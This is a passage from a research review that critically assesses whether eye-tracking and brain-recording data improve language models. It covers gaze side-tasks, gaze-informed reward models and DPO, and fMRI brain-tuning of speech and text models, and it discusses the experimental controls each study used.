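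Short runs of words can't fully explain reading times, however. *STRUCTURALCOST* (2026) tested sentences in which zero, four or nine words separate a verb from its subject. A model that counted five-word sequences failed to predict the extra time people spent at the verb. Larger neural models did no better than smaller ones, and models with restricted memory came only slightly closer to human readers.

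*Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) found that the pattern seen in reading times also appears in brain scans. The mismatch is therefore unlikely to come only from how people move their eyes or press keys.

There is also evidence that large models contain more human-like predictions than those in their final output. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can convert the activity in a middle layer into a prediction of the next word. *The Depth of a Prediction* cites a test of 30 models in which middle layers matched reading times better than the last layer. One weakness is that the researchers chose the best layer separately for each dataset and checked the fit on the same data. If the result holds up, a developer who wants human-like expectations could get some of them from an existing model without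 recording anyone.

### Language or human limits?

Human reading times could be valuable training data for a model that predicts text worse than people do. If the model gives a word a probability of 1/1,000 but readers pass over it as if it were obvious, they have evidently picked up on something the model didn't capture. But today's large models usually predict text better than people do. When a reader slows down at "Tupelo" in a sentence about Elvis Presley's birthplace and the model gives the word a high probability, the extra milliseconds reflect a fact the reader didn't know. A model trained to match that delay would have to become less certain of a correct answer.

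When developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, the small model typically learns from the larger model's probabilities for every possible next word, and the larger model is usually better at the task. By comparison, a reading time is a single noisy number about the word that appeared, with no direct information about the alternatives, and it comes from a reader who predicts text less accurately than the model in training.

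Kiegeland and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019, to imitate readers by making the models' surprisal match reading times more closely. The match improved in most of their tests, but the models generally became worse at predicting text. Some loss was likely because the training rewarded agreement with readers instead of accuracy about the next word. But the trade-off does not depend on the encyclopedic knowledge of the newest models, since it appeared in far weaker ones.

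Reading times could still add something, because a model can be better than people on average yet miss things that people expect. Oh and Linzen list as an open question whether people have knowledge that language models lack, and note that people also learn from their senses. Most people, for example, know that bananas are yellow from seeing them. Such gaps would be easier to find by recording people reading carefully chosen sentences than by recording thousands of hours of people reading the news.

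### Could human limits help a model?

Some cognitive scientists think limited memory helps children learn language, because it makes them focus on nearby words and look for general patterns instead of storing every sentence. If so, a model might benefit from human limits even when they make its predictions less exact.

Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, tested fading memory in small language models trained on 10 million or 100 million words. A standard model has equal access to every earlier token in its context. The researchers instead gave tokens less weight the further back they were. When the fading began immediately, the models learned worse and made many spelling errors. Models that kept the most recent 5 to 10 tokens intact, with only older ones fading, learned slightly better than those with perfect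 memory. They scored 1 percentage point higher on a grammar test with the smaller dataset and 2.3 points higher with the larger one. Their improvement in next-word prediction was about as small as the normal variation between training runs, but it appeared consistently when the researchers compared otherwise identical runs.

This supports the idea that human-like limits can help when text is very scarce. But it gives developers little reason to record readers, because Thamma and Heilbron added the limit with a small change to the model's design and used no reading data in training. The models that learned better from text also became worse at predicting reading times, so a developer who had used reading times to choose between the two designs would have picked the one that learned less well. The researchers also expect the benefit to shrink with billions or trillions of tokens, since a model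 with that much text can learn that nearby words usually matter most.

Human limits are more useful when a developer wants to know about them. A model that writes instructions for patients should avoid sentences that patients can't follow, but how easily the model processes a sentence is a poor guide to how easily patients will. Fine-tuning on reading times can make it a better guide. In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 models on how much people slow down in garden-path sentences. At one point in the sentences, the original models had ranked sentences like the one about Anna as harder than sentences like "The horse raced past the barn fell". People find the second kind harder at that point, and after fine-tuning the models ranked them the same way. The models also became better at predicting reading times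 for ordinary text.

As with Kiegeland and colleagues' models, there was a drawback. The smallest model's perplexity on a set of stories rose from 53 to 80. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next word, so at 80 the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 80 equally likely options. A developer could avoid this by training a separate model to estimate difficulty and leaving the writing model unchanged. The separate model would need far less data than pretraining does, and to estimate difficulty it should learn to reflect a reader's ignorance and forgetfulness.

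Existing text can't show where a reader stopped following an answer that a model has just written, and the reader may not be able to say. An eye-tracking or brain recording might show it. But people slow down over passages that interest them as well as passages that confuse them, so a developer would still need ratings or comprehension questions to tell which slowdowns to train the model to avoid.

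## Does eye-tracking data make language models better?

Models trained with eye-tracking data have often done slightly better than models trained without it, mostly on tasks with only a few hundred or a few thousand labelled examples. It is much less clear that the eye movements caused the improvement. Adding eye-tracking data usually changes other things too, such as the number of parameters, the amount of training text or the number of settings researchers can tune, and any of these can raise a score.

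### Five ways to train on gaze

The simplest method gives the model a side task. Suppose a developer wants a model that decides whether film reviews are positive. The developer adds a second output, which predicts reading measures such as total reading time for each word, and trains the model to reduce a combined loss:

L = L_task + λ·L_gaze

L_task measures the model's errors on the reviews, L_gaze measures its errors on the reading times, and λ sets how much the reading-time errors count. At λ = 0, the gaze data have no effect. If λ is very large, training will make the predicted reading times slightly more accurate even when that makes more verdicts on the reviews wrong. λ also has to compensate for the different units of the two losses. If the task loss is 0.5 and the predicted reading times are typically off by 60 ms, the squared error is 3,600, so the reviews would hardly matter at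 λ = 1. Setting λ to 0.0001 reduces the gaze part to 0.36.

The reading data can come from texts other than the reviews. The developer can discard the second output after training, so nobody needs an eye tracker to use the finished model. Klerke and colleagues used a side task like this for their sentence-shortening model in 2016.

Another method uses gaze data to shape attention, the weights a language model gives to other words when it combines their information to process a word. Researchers can penalise the model when these weights differ from the share of time that readers spent on each word. In the invented recording of the sentence about Anna, the reader spent 520 of 2,110 ms on "kitchen", so its target weight would be about 25%, while the skipped "the" would get zero. Barrett and colleagues used gaze to guide attention in 2018. Researchers can also use gaze to block attention to some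 words, or build it into the attention calculation. *Gaze-infused BERT* (2024) takes the last approach with BERT, a model Google released in 2018 that is mainly used to classify text, and reports consistent gains on 15 datasets.

Researchers can also add gaze to the input. A model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Researchers can append the reading measures to that list, or convert them into a second vector and add it to the first. The model then needs gaze data for every new text it processes. Recording a reader each time is impractical, so researchers usually have another model predict the gaze. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues list 23 studies in their review, and only eight of them used recorded gaze.

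A stranger approach uses scanpaths to rearrange the word vectors in the order in which someone looked at the words. The sentence about Anna becomes "While Anna painted kitchen kitchen caught painted kitchen caught fire". Words that the reader returned to appear several times, and words that the reader skipped are left out. A small additional network then processes the vectors in that order.

A reward model can use gaze as evidence of which answer a person prefers. If an eye tracker records the person reading the answers, the reward model gets information about that person that the text doesn't contain. Software can also predict gaze from the text, but its predictions contain no information about the person.

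### What else could explain a gain?

If a model scores 72% with gaze data and 70% without it, the gain may not come from how people read. Noise can stop a model from memorising a small dataset, and gaze features often come with extra layers, so either could explain the gain. To check, researchers can shuffle the reading times, so that "kitchen" gets the time that belongs to another word, and train the model again. If it still scores 72%, what the readers did made no difference. Kiegeland and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 models to imitate readers, ran extra experiments with random reading times for this reason.

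Researchers can also replace the reading times with each word's length and frequency, which influence reading times but require no recordings. If the model trained with gaze data was also trained on a novel that the other model wasn't, researchers need a third model trained on the novel without gaze data.

### Gains with few examples

In *Pre-Trained Language Models Augmented with Synthetic Scanpaths for Natural Language Understanding* (2023), Deng, Prasse and colleagues trained a scanpath generator on recordings of 69 people, then connected it to BERT. They tested reordered scanpaths on GLUE, a collection of language tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives average scores over eight tasks.

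| Labelled examples per task | BERT | BERT with simulated scanpaths |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60.5 | 62.8 |
| 500 | 67.2 | 68.6 |
| 1,000 | 70.5 | 71.8 |
| All (2,500 to 392,000) | 78.5 | 78.5 |

With 200 examples, the scanpaths added 2.3 points. A straight line between the first two rows suggests that labelling about 100 more examples per task would have added as much. With all the data, the average gain disappeared, and the score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 53.9 to 50.2. The researchers point out that word order matters more for that task than the order in which people look at the words.

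Their other experiment includes something close to a shuffled-gaze control. They trained models to judge the sentiment of 994 sentences for which they had eye-tracking recordings of seven readers. BERT alone scored 82.9 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 100. Adding human scanpaths raised the score to 85.8, and adding simulated ones raised it to 85.4. But when they trained the generator only on the sentiment task, without human eye movements, the model still scored 85.0. The standard errors are one to two points, too large to distinguish the three versions with scanpaths. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that human eye movements produced the gain, which may have come from the additional network or from averaging the model's predictions over seven word orders.

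A follow-up, *Fine-Tuning Pre-Trained Language Models with Gaze Supervision* (Deng, Prasse and colleagues, 2024), reports that gaze supervision gave better results on GLUE than both ordinary fine-tuning and standard methods of adding altered copies of training examples. This makes it less likely that arbitrary variation in the text would have worked as well. A generator that had never learned from human readers would be a stricter comparison.

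### Reading more like a person

*From Human Reading to NLM Understanding* (Dini, Domenichelli and colleagues, 2025) tested gaze more broadly and found no overall gain. The researchers used recordings of 12 people who each read an Agatha Christie novel of about 56,000 words. Their model was RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer relative of BERT. Because people read differently, the researchers trained a separate set of models for each reader instead of averaging the recordings.

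The researchers compared seven ways of combining training on five eye-tracking measures of reading with training on ten language tasks. The best method first trained the model to predict the eye-tracking measures, then trained all its parameters on the task. It averaged 0.82, compared with 0.83 for a model that had never trained on gaze. Alternating between gaze and the task gave 0.81. Versions that could adjust only the last layers scored between 0.50 and 0.71, but much of that gap probably comes from the restriction, since the model without gaze could adjust all its parameters.

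One task was to predict how complex people would judge a sentence to be. Reading times should be more likely to help with this than with other tasks, but the best versions with gaze data only matched the 0.91 that the model scored without it. On a small dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the best version with gaze data scored 0.75, compared with 0.77 without it.

Training on gaze data raised the correlation between attention in RoBERTa's last layer and human reading times from 0.12 to 0.29. Depending on the method, much of this increase remained after training on the tasks. Models trained only on the tasks averaged 0.08. Dini and colleagues see this as useful for interpretability, since it makes the model's internal processing look more like human reading. But people spend longer reading long words, so attention weights might come to follow word length without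 the model learning anything deeper about how people read. The models with more human-like attention weren't better at the tasks.

Gaze training also compressed the model's internal representations of sentences, reducing the number of independent dimensions in the last layer from 297 to 160. The researchers suggest that this could eventually lead to more efficient models. However, training on the tasks alone also compressed the representations, in some cases far more, so the effect isn't specific to gaze.

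Kiegeland and colleagues trained GPT-2 to imitate readers more closely. Some of their training sets had only about 1,100 words, but the improvement carried over to other readers and texts. Models trained on data from people reading short passages from various sources also became better at predicting how a different group read newspaper articles, and surprisal's contribution to those predictions rose by 23 to 30%. This is fairly good evidence that the models learned something general about reading.

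That knowledge did not make them better language models. Besides predicting text less accurately, most of them did slightly worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Their writing also tended to become more repetitive. After training on the short passages, the largest model's ratio of distinct to total words fell from 85% to 69%. Penalising the model for moving away from its original predictions kept the ratio at 77%, but a strong penalty also reduced the improvement in predicting reading times. The researchers also looked for the gains on language tasks reported in earlier gaze studies, but found none.

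### Does the text explain the gain?

Training on the text in a gaze dataset can help or harm a model even without the gaze data. In *Exploring the Integration of Eye Movement Data on Word Embeddings*, Travi, Leclercq and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment that separates the effect of the text from the effect of the gaze data. They recorded the eye movements of 76 people reading short stories in Spanish, 20 in all, each about 800 words long. They used the recordings to adjust two simple models that had already been trained on 22 million sentences of Spanish wiki text. One was Word2Vec, which gives each word a vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. The other was AWD-LSTM, a small language model.

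The researchers trained each model on the stories either in their original order or in the order readers looked at the words, with and without a side task of predicting reading times. To make the comparison fair, they repeated the original stories until the two versions had roughly the same amount of text. They then checked how closely the similarities between the models' word vectors matched people's ratings of word similarity.

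| Training after the wiki text | Word2Vec | AWD-LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Stories in their original order | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Original order, with reading times | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Order of fixations | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Order of fixations, with reading times | 0.39 | 0.35 |

The figures are correlations with human ratings of 216 word pairs. Training on the stories made Word2Vec worse, and adding reading times recovered most, but not all, of the loss. The language model improved from 0.23 to 0.35 in the best case, but the stories alone account for about two thirds of that gain.

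Travi and colleagues slightly overstate the benefit when they call it limited but largely consistent. In two further tests with abstract and concrete words, reading times made little difference to the language model. The researchers found many of the differences statistically significant by repeatedly drawing samples from the same 216 word pairs. Drawing more samples can make even a tiny difference look significant, but it can't make up for having so few pairs.

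More importantly for large-scale training, the average results hardly changed for word pairs that weren't in the stories. The recordings covered about 3,000 different words, and what the models learned from them doesn't seem to have carried over to other words. The reading-time task may have encouraged this, because each word had one target, averaged over all its appearances and all the readers, which the models could memorise without learning how context affects reading. Word2Vec did learn the targets almost perfectly.

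### Can gaze reveal which answer people prefer?

Gaze can reveal preferences only if people read answers they like differently from answers they don't. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *OASST-ETC Dataset* by recording the eye movements of 24 people as they compared pairs of chatbot answers. The answers came from an existing collection in which other people had marked which answer was better.

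Readers spent more time per word on the rejected answers and looked at their words more often. The difference in total reading time was about 0.2 standard deviations. If the differences followed a bell curve, someone who always guessed that the answer with less reading time per word was the one labelled better in the existing collection would be right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The researchers used those labels in the analysis instead of their own participants' choices. Gaze might be more informative when it comes from the person making the judgement.

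The preferred answers had slightly longer words, which normally take more time to read, so word length doesn't explain the result. But the preferred answers were also longer on average, and people may have spent less time per word because they skimmed them. A reward model can count words without an eye tracker, so a fair test would compare answers of the same length.

Researchers at the same company had already trained reward models with gaze data. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy gains of more than 10%, now one of the most prominent results in the field. The gaze data came from two existing models that predicted it from the text, not from recordings of people reading the answers. The researchers kept both models fixed while they trained the reward models.

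The reward models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and learned from about 6,000 pairs of answers in each of two datasets. On the first, the accuracy of one Llama 3 model rose from 65.5% to 71.5% with the best combination of gaze features. On the second, it rose from 53.3% to 62.4%. The second gain is 9.1 percentage points, or about 33 more correct choices out of 364 test pairs. In relative terms it is 17%, and the paper's "over 10%" is also a relative figure. Every combination of model and gaze features in the two main experiments beat the corresponding model without gaze.

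The relative gains were even larger on a separate benchmark, where a Mistral model's accuracy rose from 41.2% to 60.5%. But guessing between two answers would score about 50%, so much of this gain only brought the reward model up to chance. The researchers attribute the weak baselines to small models and small training sets.

It is hard to see how predicted gaze could help this much by adding new information. The predictor gets the same question and answer as the reward model, so its output can't show how anyone reacted to them. It could still add general knowledge about reading from earlier recordings, or put information from the text in a more convenient form. But one of the two predictors was trained on only about 800 sentences, none of them written for this task. Compared with the recordings of 24 readers, that predictor's estimates showed a weaker difference in total reading time, and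 they showed no significant difference in the number of fixations.

The reward models with gaze data also had extra layers to process it, and some had additional input tokens. The baseline was the same reward model without any of these additions. Feeding the extra layers shuffled gaze data, or word length and frequency, would have helped show how much of the gain depends on human reading. The study shows that adding the output of another text-processing model can help a weak reward model, but this doesn't make a strong case for recording more people.

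### Recorded gaze and grammar

In *AlEYEgnment*, Bondar, Reich and Jäger (2025) used recorded gaze for a narrower purpose. They aimed to make a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model recognise ungrammatical sentences. Their data came from 38 people, who each read either the grammatical or the ungrammatical sentence from each of 153 pairs.

The researchers started with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that does without a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on pairs of outputs, making the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Kiegeland et al. (2024), in *The Pupil Becomes the Master*, had earlier combined DPO with eye-tracking feedback to control the sentiment of generated text. Bondar and colleagues added a gaze term to the loss:

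L = L_DPO + α · cos(h₁, h₀) · ‖g₁ − g₀‖

h₁ and h₀ are the model's internal representations of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Their cosine is close to 1 when the model represents the sentences almost identically. g₁ and g₀ contain reading measures for the two sentences, such as the number of fixations and the total time, and the last factor is the distance between g₁ and g₀. α plays the same role as λ in the side-task method. If people read two sentences very differently but the model represents them almost identically, the loss is large and the optimiser pushes the representations apart.

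The results below are correlations between the model's verdicts and the correct answers, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. "Familiar" sentences resemble those in the training data, and "unfamiliar" ones come from different sources.

| Training | Familiar sentences | Unfamiliar sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.473 | 0.428 |
| DPO with text only | 0.460 | 0.406 |
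| DPO with the cosine but no gaze | 0.471 | 0.452 |
| DPO with gaze | 0.510 | 0.502 |

This is the most encouraging result for recorded gaze. The third row makes it stronger than a simple comparison with text, because pushing the two representations apart helped more when the push was weighted by readers' behaviour. The model also needed no gaze data at test time.

The result may still have an explanation that doesn't involve human reading. The distance between two gaze vectors can never be negative, so in this formula it can't indicate which sentence is grammatical. It only changes how hard training pushes the sentences apart. If a typical distance is 3, removing gaze also makes the push a third as strong, unless the researchers adjust α to compensate. Giving each pair of sentences the gaze distance from another pair would keep the average strength the same and test whether readers' reactions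 to those particular sentences matter.

Averaging the gaze data over readers reduced the score on unfamiliar sentences from 0.502 to 0.455, about the same as without gaze. This is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' explanation. They expect gaze to show how serious each grammatical error is, and averaging should make that clearer because it removes differences between individuals. One possible reason for the drop is that the unaveraged version used 20 randomly chosen pairs of readers for each pair of sentences, which gave the model more varied training examples. But no one read both versions of a sentence, so each of those 20 gaze distances also reflects how differently two people read in general.

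### The mouse did better than the eyes

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, collected gaze in conditions closer to ordinary chatbot use. Online workers chose topics that interested them, asked chatbots questions and rated the answers. A website used their webcams to estimate where they were looking and recorded their mouse movements. The final dataset covers 59 people, and the main analysis uses 695 side-by-side comparisons of two answers.

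The text alone was a weak predictor of which answer a person would prefer. A reward model given only the text was right about 55% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model from 2026, was right 53% of the time. The answers all came from capable chatbots, and the workers didn't know the topics well, so there were few obvious mistakes to go by. Behaviour should be most useful in this situation, because the preference depends more on the person than on the text.

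The researchers therefore trained a reward model on features such as how long someone spent on each answer and how far they read. They then used each reward model's predictions to train eight small language models with a version of DPO, and had another AI model score the language models' answers out of 10.

| What the reward model used | Correct predictions | Improvement in answers (points out of 10) |
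|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Gaze, without mouse | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Mouse, without gaze | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64.2% | 0.19 |

Adding gaze to the mouse data raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, or about 10 of the 695 comparisons. When Chang and colleagues used the predictions to train language models, adding gaze nearly halved the improvement. The abstract reports that implicit feedback nearly tripled the gain in answer quality, but that figure comes from the version without gaze. The researchers suspect that the version with gaze overfitted to noise in the webcam data, particularly for long answers.

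Mouse movements worked well partly because people have to scroll through long answers, which shows how far they have read. Short answers don't require scrolling, and for those the reward model relied more on gaze. The experiment also tracked gaze with a webcam, which is much less accurate than a laboratory eye tracker. The results therefore don't rule out that gaze is useful, but a company can already collect mouse movements from its users without buying any equipment.

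Even the accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high. The researchers chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the cases they later used for testing. When they kept every feature, accuracy was 60.7%, still about five points above the text-only model. Some of the features they considered also cover the time when people were recording their preference. If someone has already picked the left answer and looks back at it while filling in the form, their gaze reflects a choice they have already made.

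The study also trained language models directly on people's stated preferences, which improved them by only 0.11 points. But the stated preferences came without any measure of confidence, so the researchers had to use a different version of DPO for them, and the result doesn't show that mouse movements are better evidence than asking people. Asking people how sure they were might have narrowed the gap.

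### Could gaze help with pretraining?

None of these experiments shows that gaze data improves pretraining at scale. Nearly all of them start with a model already trained on a large amount of text and add gaze data when adapting it to a task. Two studies in Lopez-Cardona and colleagues' review deal with language modelling itself. One gave total reading times to a small recurrent network, and the other used them to manage what a BERT-based model kept in a cache. Both used reading times that the researchers' own software had predicted.

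Eye-tracking data is most likely to help when a model learns from about as much text as a child does. In the BabyLM challenge, researchers compete to train good models on 10 million or 100 million words. The novel in Dini and colleagues' experiment would make up about one word in 180 of the smaller dataset, compared with one in 200 million of Llama 3's training data. A few recordings of that size could plausibly affect what a small model learns.

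A good experiment would train four copies of a model on the same 10 million words. The first would also learn to predict recorded reading times, the second would learn to predict the same times in shuffled order, the third would learn to predict word length and frequency, and the fourth would have no side task. If the first copy predicted new text and recognised grammatical sentences better than the other three, the gaze data would be the likely reason. The experiment would need only modest computing power.

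Training a model to predict reading times as a side task could still help despite Kiegeland and colleagues' results. If the side task has its own output, the model could learn where people slow down without copying their uncertainty about the next word. But it might learn to predict reading times just from word length and frequency, which it can easily get from the text.

A gain at 10 million words might also disappear with more text. In the GLUE experiments, simulated scanpaths helped about as much as 100 extra examples when the model had 200, but didn't help on average when it had the full datasets.

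## Do brain recordings make language models better?

Training on brain recordings has made small speech models better at several tasks, but text models have gained much less. Some of these experiments have better controls than most of the eye-tracking ones, and those controls make it unlikely that noise alone explains the gains in speech models. They also suggest that training a small speech model with a larger language model often improves it about as much as training it on brain recordings.

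### Prediction, decoding and training

Much of the research on language models and the brain measures how well a model's internal activity predicts a person's brain activity. In *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains*, researchers gave GPT-2 XL the same Harry Potter chapter that people had read in an MEG scanner. They then fitted a linear formula to predict the brain's response to each word from the activity of one layer. Its predictions tended to be worst for passages about emotions, social situations or physical surroundings. When the researchers fine-tuned models on tasks about those subjects, using ordinary training data rather than brain recordings, the models' activity predicted the recordings better.

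Models that are better at their tasks often predict brain activity better. *Better audio representations are more brain-like* (2025) compares 36 audio models and reports a correlation above 0.8 between their overall performance on six hearing tasks and their similarity to brain activity. The similarity emerged early in pretraining, although nobody had trained the models to resemble a brain. Freteault, Le Clei and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of auditory artificial networks with massive individual fMRI brain data*, take such correlations as a reason to train directly on brain recordings. But the similarity may be only a result of better performance, in which case increasing it would not improve the model.

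Decoding goes in the opposite direction, from brain activity to words, as in d'Ascoli and colleagues' word-guessing experiment. It could help people who can no longer speak or move, but a successful decoder would give a developer only more text.

Brain recordings are training data for a language model only when researchers use them to change the model, which Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) call brain-tuning in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*.

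### How brain-tuning works

Moussa and colleagues worked with models that take in sound. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Play the same audio to a person and to the model. Eight people each listened to 27 podcast stories, 6.4 hours in total, while an fMRI scanner took an image of their brain every two seconds.
2. Line up the two in time. The model processes the latest 16 seconds of audio, then moves forward a tenth of a second and repeats. This gives about 20 outputs per brain image, so the researchers reduce them to the scanner's rate. They also allow for the blood response, which they spread over ten seconds.
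3. Discard the noisiest parts of the brain. An fMRI image consists of voxels, small cubes of tissue. If a voxel responds differently each time the person hears the same story, its signal is mostly noise. Between 30,000 and 50,000 voxels per person passed this test.
4. Add a layer that predicts each voxel's value from the model's internal activity. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded values.
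5. Let the optimiser reduce this loss by adjusting both the new layer and most of the model's original parameters.

The last step separates brain-tuning from studies that only predict brain activity, which leave the model unchanged. To use the tuned model for another task, the researchers replace the brain-prediction layer with one for that task.

Each listener provided 11,543 images of 40,000 voxels each, or about 460 million numbers, far more than an eye tracker's few reading measures per word. But much of this data is redundant. *BrainWavLM* (Vattikonda, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) found that 100 patterns captured more than 70% of the variation in how voxels across the brain related to its speech model.

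### The gains in speech models

Moussa and colleagues tuned three widely used speech models on brain recordings, using versions of Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper with about 90 million parameters each. They tested the models on six tasks, such as transcribing speech and working out that "Wake me up at eight o'clock" is a request to set an alarm. Brain-tuning improved performance on every task except recognising emotions, where one model got slightly better and two got slightly worse.

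This is a good result for so little data. Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT originally trained on about 960 hours of audio, so the 6.4 hours of stories added less than 0.7%. After brain-tuning, the small HuBERT performed nearly as well as a version with 320 million parameters.

However, the tests probably overstate how much the method helps. For most tasks, the researchers averaged the scores over all of a model's layers, while a developer would use the best layer or fine-tune the whole model. Whisper improved greatly, but before tuning it often did little better than always giving the most common answer. The researchers tuned and tested only the half of Whisper that processes sound, not the half that writes the transcript.

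They also describe the gains as better "semantic understanding". But two of the tasks that improved most were identifying which speech sounds occurred in a clip and telling which of three groups of test sentences the clip came from. One group is meant to show differences in dialect, and the other two to cover a range of speech sounds. The researchers count these tasks as semantic because speech models also improved at them after learning to imitate text models. This evidence is indirect, since a speech model may learn things about language other than meaning by imitating a text model.

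Vattikonda and colleagues used much more data per person, from three people who each listened to 18 to 20 hours of stories. After tuning, their speech model predicted brain activity 12.5% better. Its later layers contained more information about the meanings of words and less about their sound. They didn't test whether the model got better at any practical task.

Freteault and colleagues tuned SoundNet, a small network (2.5 million parameters) that recognises sounds in general, on fMRI recordings from six people who each watched 36 hours of the television series *Friends*. They then tested it on a large collection of hearing tasks. It improved most on tasks with few training examples, where it did about as well as the best models of any size. In the eye-tracking experiments on text classification, gains also shrank as labelled examples became plentiful.

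Brain recordings should help speech models more than text models. A speech model has to learn what words mean from audio alone, and it usually does so poorly. Listeners' brains respond to meaning, so their recordings can supply some of what the model lacks. A text model has already learned a great deal about meaning from written words.

### The gains in text models

In *Inducing bias from bilingual brains into language models*, Negi, Oota and Deniz (2025) used fMRI recordings of six native Mandarin speakers, also fluent in English, reading 11 stories in both languages. They used seven of the stories to tune an English and a Chinese version of BERT, then tested both on standard language tasks. The table shows averages of the scores they report.

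| Model and recordings | English tasks, before and after | Chinese tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| English BERT, people reading English | 78.1 → 78.6 | 51.5 → 51.2 |
| Chinese BERT, people reading Chinese | 72.0 → 72.0 | 59.0 → 59.1 |

The largest average gain is about half a point, and nearly half of that comes from one task, judging whether English sentences are grammatical. Negi and colleagues report improvements on six of the seven Chinese tasks for the Chinese model, but two of those six scores didn't change. They also conclude that tuning in one language helps in the other, but on average it didn't.

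Negi, Oota and colleagues later extended the work to multilingual models in *Brain-informed Fine-tuning for improved multilingual understanding in Language Models* (2025). After tuning, the model improved on eight of nine English tasks and all seven Chinese ones. It also improved in two of three languages that the participants didn't speak fluently. These results are more consistent than the earlier ones, but counting improved tasks treats a gain of 0.1 points the same as a gain of 5.

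Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, ran the broadest test, with more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning and other aspects of language. They tuned BERT, GPT-2 and a Llama model with a billion parameters on two sets of fMRI recordings. In one, eight people had read a Harry Potter chapter for about 40 minutes. In the other, six people had read stories for a little over two hours. To stop the models from forgetting how to predict text, the researchers kept that task in the loss:

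L = 0.1 · L_text + 10 · L_brain

The loss L_brain falls as the predicted voxel values correlate more closely with the recorded ones. The tuned models did better than the original ones in most combinations of model and recordings, but worse in some.

Merlin and Toneva also did the reverse, training models to predict brain activity as badly as possible while still predicting text well. These "brain-misaligned" models generally did worse on the language tasks. The researchers conclude that similarity to the brain is crucial to a model's linguistic ability. A simpler explanation is that a reader's brain responds to meaning and grammar, so a model has to lose some of its information about both to become bad at predicting that response. The experiment suggests that models and brains rely on some of the same information, but not that brain recordings contain information a good text model lacks.

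In both projects, people read one word at a time, and for much less time than people listened in the speech experiments. The evidence is therefore weakest for ordinary reading, which is how people would produce recordings for most written text.

Less successful attempts may also be harder to find. *Inducing human like biases in moral reasoning LMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an effort to improve language models' moral reasoning with fMRI data and reports an inconclusive result.

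### Would any extra signal have worked?

The main objection to brain-tuning, as with eye-tracking data, is that the gains may come from noise or from extra training material. Predicting thousands of noisy voxels could act as regularisation, meaning that it keeps the model from overfitting.

Moussa and colleagues tested both possibilities. When they shuffled blocks of brain images so that the responses no longer matched the stories, tuning on them made the models worse. They also trained Wav2vec 2.0 further on the stories without brain data, and its performance hardly changed. So the match between the brain activity and the audio mattered in these speech models.

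In other controls, which were less favorable to brain recordings, the researchers replaced the brain data with the internal activity of other models processing the same stories. Training on activity from a larger version of Whisper generally worked less well than training on brain data. But activity from Llama 2, a text model, worked slightly better than brain data on the two tasks where brain-tuning had helped Wav2vec 2.0 most.

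Vattikonda and colleagues made a similar comparison. Their speech model's predictions of brain activity improved by 12.5% after training on brain recordings and by 11.1% after training on the activity of an earlier Llama model. The difference is surprisingly small, because brain data should have a large advantage in a test of predicting brain activity. The two versions also contained about the same amount of information about word meanings at the layer the researchers had tuned. Unlike brain recordings, Llama's activity can be collected for any transcript without scanning anyone's brain.

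For text models, the controls are less convincing. Merlin and Toneva's tuned models beat models trained with shuffled brain images in every combination they tried. However, shuffled images can damage a model, as they did in Moussa and colleagues' experiment, so a tuned model could win this comparison without having improved. The training objectives also differed, because the models given shuffled images were trained to predict them badly, while the brain-tuned models were trained to predict the real ones well. A cleaner control would use ordinary brain-tuning with shuffled images.

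Negi and colleagues' first study compared brain-tuned models only with the original ones, so it can't rule out regularisation. In their later study, models tuned on recordings of bilingual people did better on six of seven tasks than models tuned on recordings of monolingual people. This is some evidence against a generic effect, since both sets of recordings came from fMRI. But two groups can also differ in how still they lie or how closely they pay attention, and either would affect recording quality.

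The most useful experiment not yet done would compare a text model tuned on brain data with one tuned to imitate a stronger text model on the same stories. If the model tuned on brain data did better, the recordings would probably contain information that today's models can't supply.

### More hours of recording

Vaidya, Antonello and Huth (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Encoding Models on Slow fMRI Improves Prediction for Fast ECoG*, measured how the benefit of brain-tuning grows with the amount of data. They tuned a speech model on fMRI recordings of three people listening to stories. Then they tested how well the model predicted brain signals from nine other people, patients who had listened to a 30-minute podcast with electrodes on the surface of their brains.

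The tuned model predicted the electrode recordings better than the original, but the power of its prediction error fell by only about 1.2% for slow changes in the signal and 0.6% for faster ones. The people, the stories and the recording method were all new to the model, so it must have learned something general about how brains respond to speech. The test didn't measure whether the model got better at understanding speech.

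The improvement grew with the logarithm of the number of stories, N:

improvement ≈ m · log₂ N

Here m is the gain from each doubling of the number of stories. The stories averaged about 11 minutes, so going from one story to two takes about 11 more minutes of scanning per person. Going from 50 to 100 takes about nine and a half more hours and brings the same gain. Going from 100 to 1,000 would take another 170 hours per person and add only half as much as the first 100 stories did.

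Under any law of this form, doubling the total requires as much new recording as has already been done, and it halves the value of one more hour. Text also brings diminishing returns, but for a long time developers could keep multiplying the amount they used because the web was full of it.

### The Brain2Qwerty experiment

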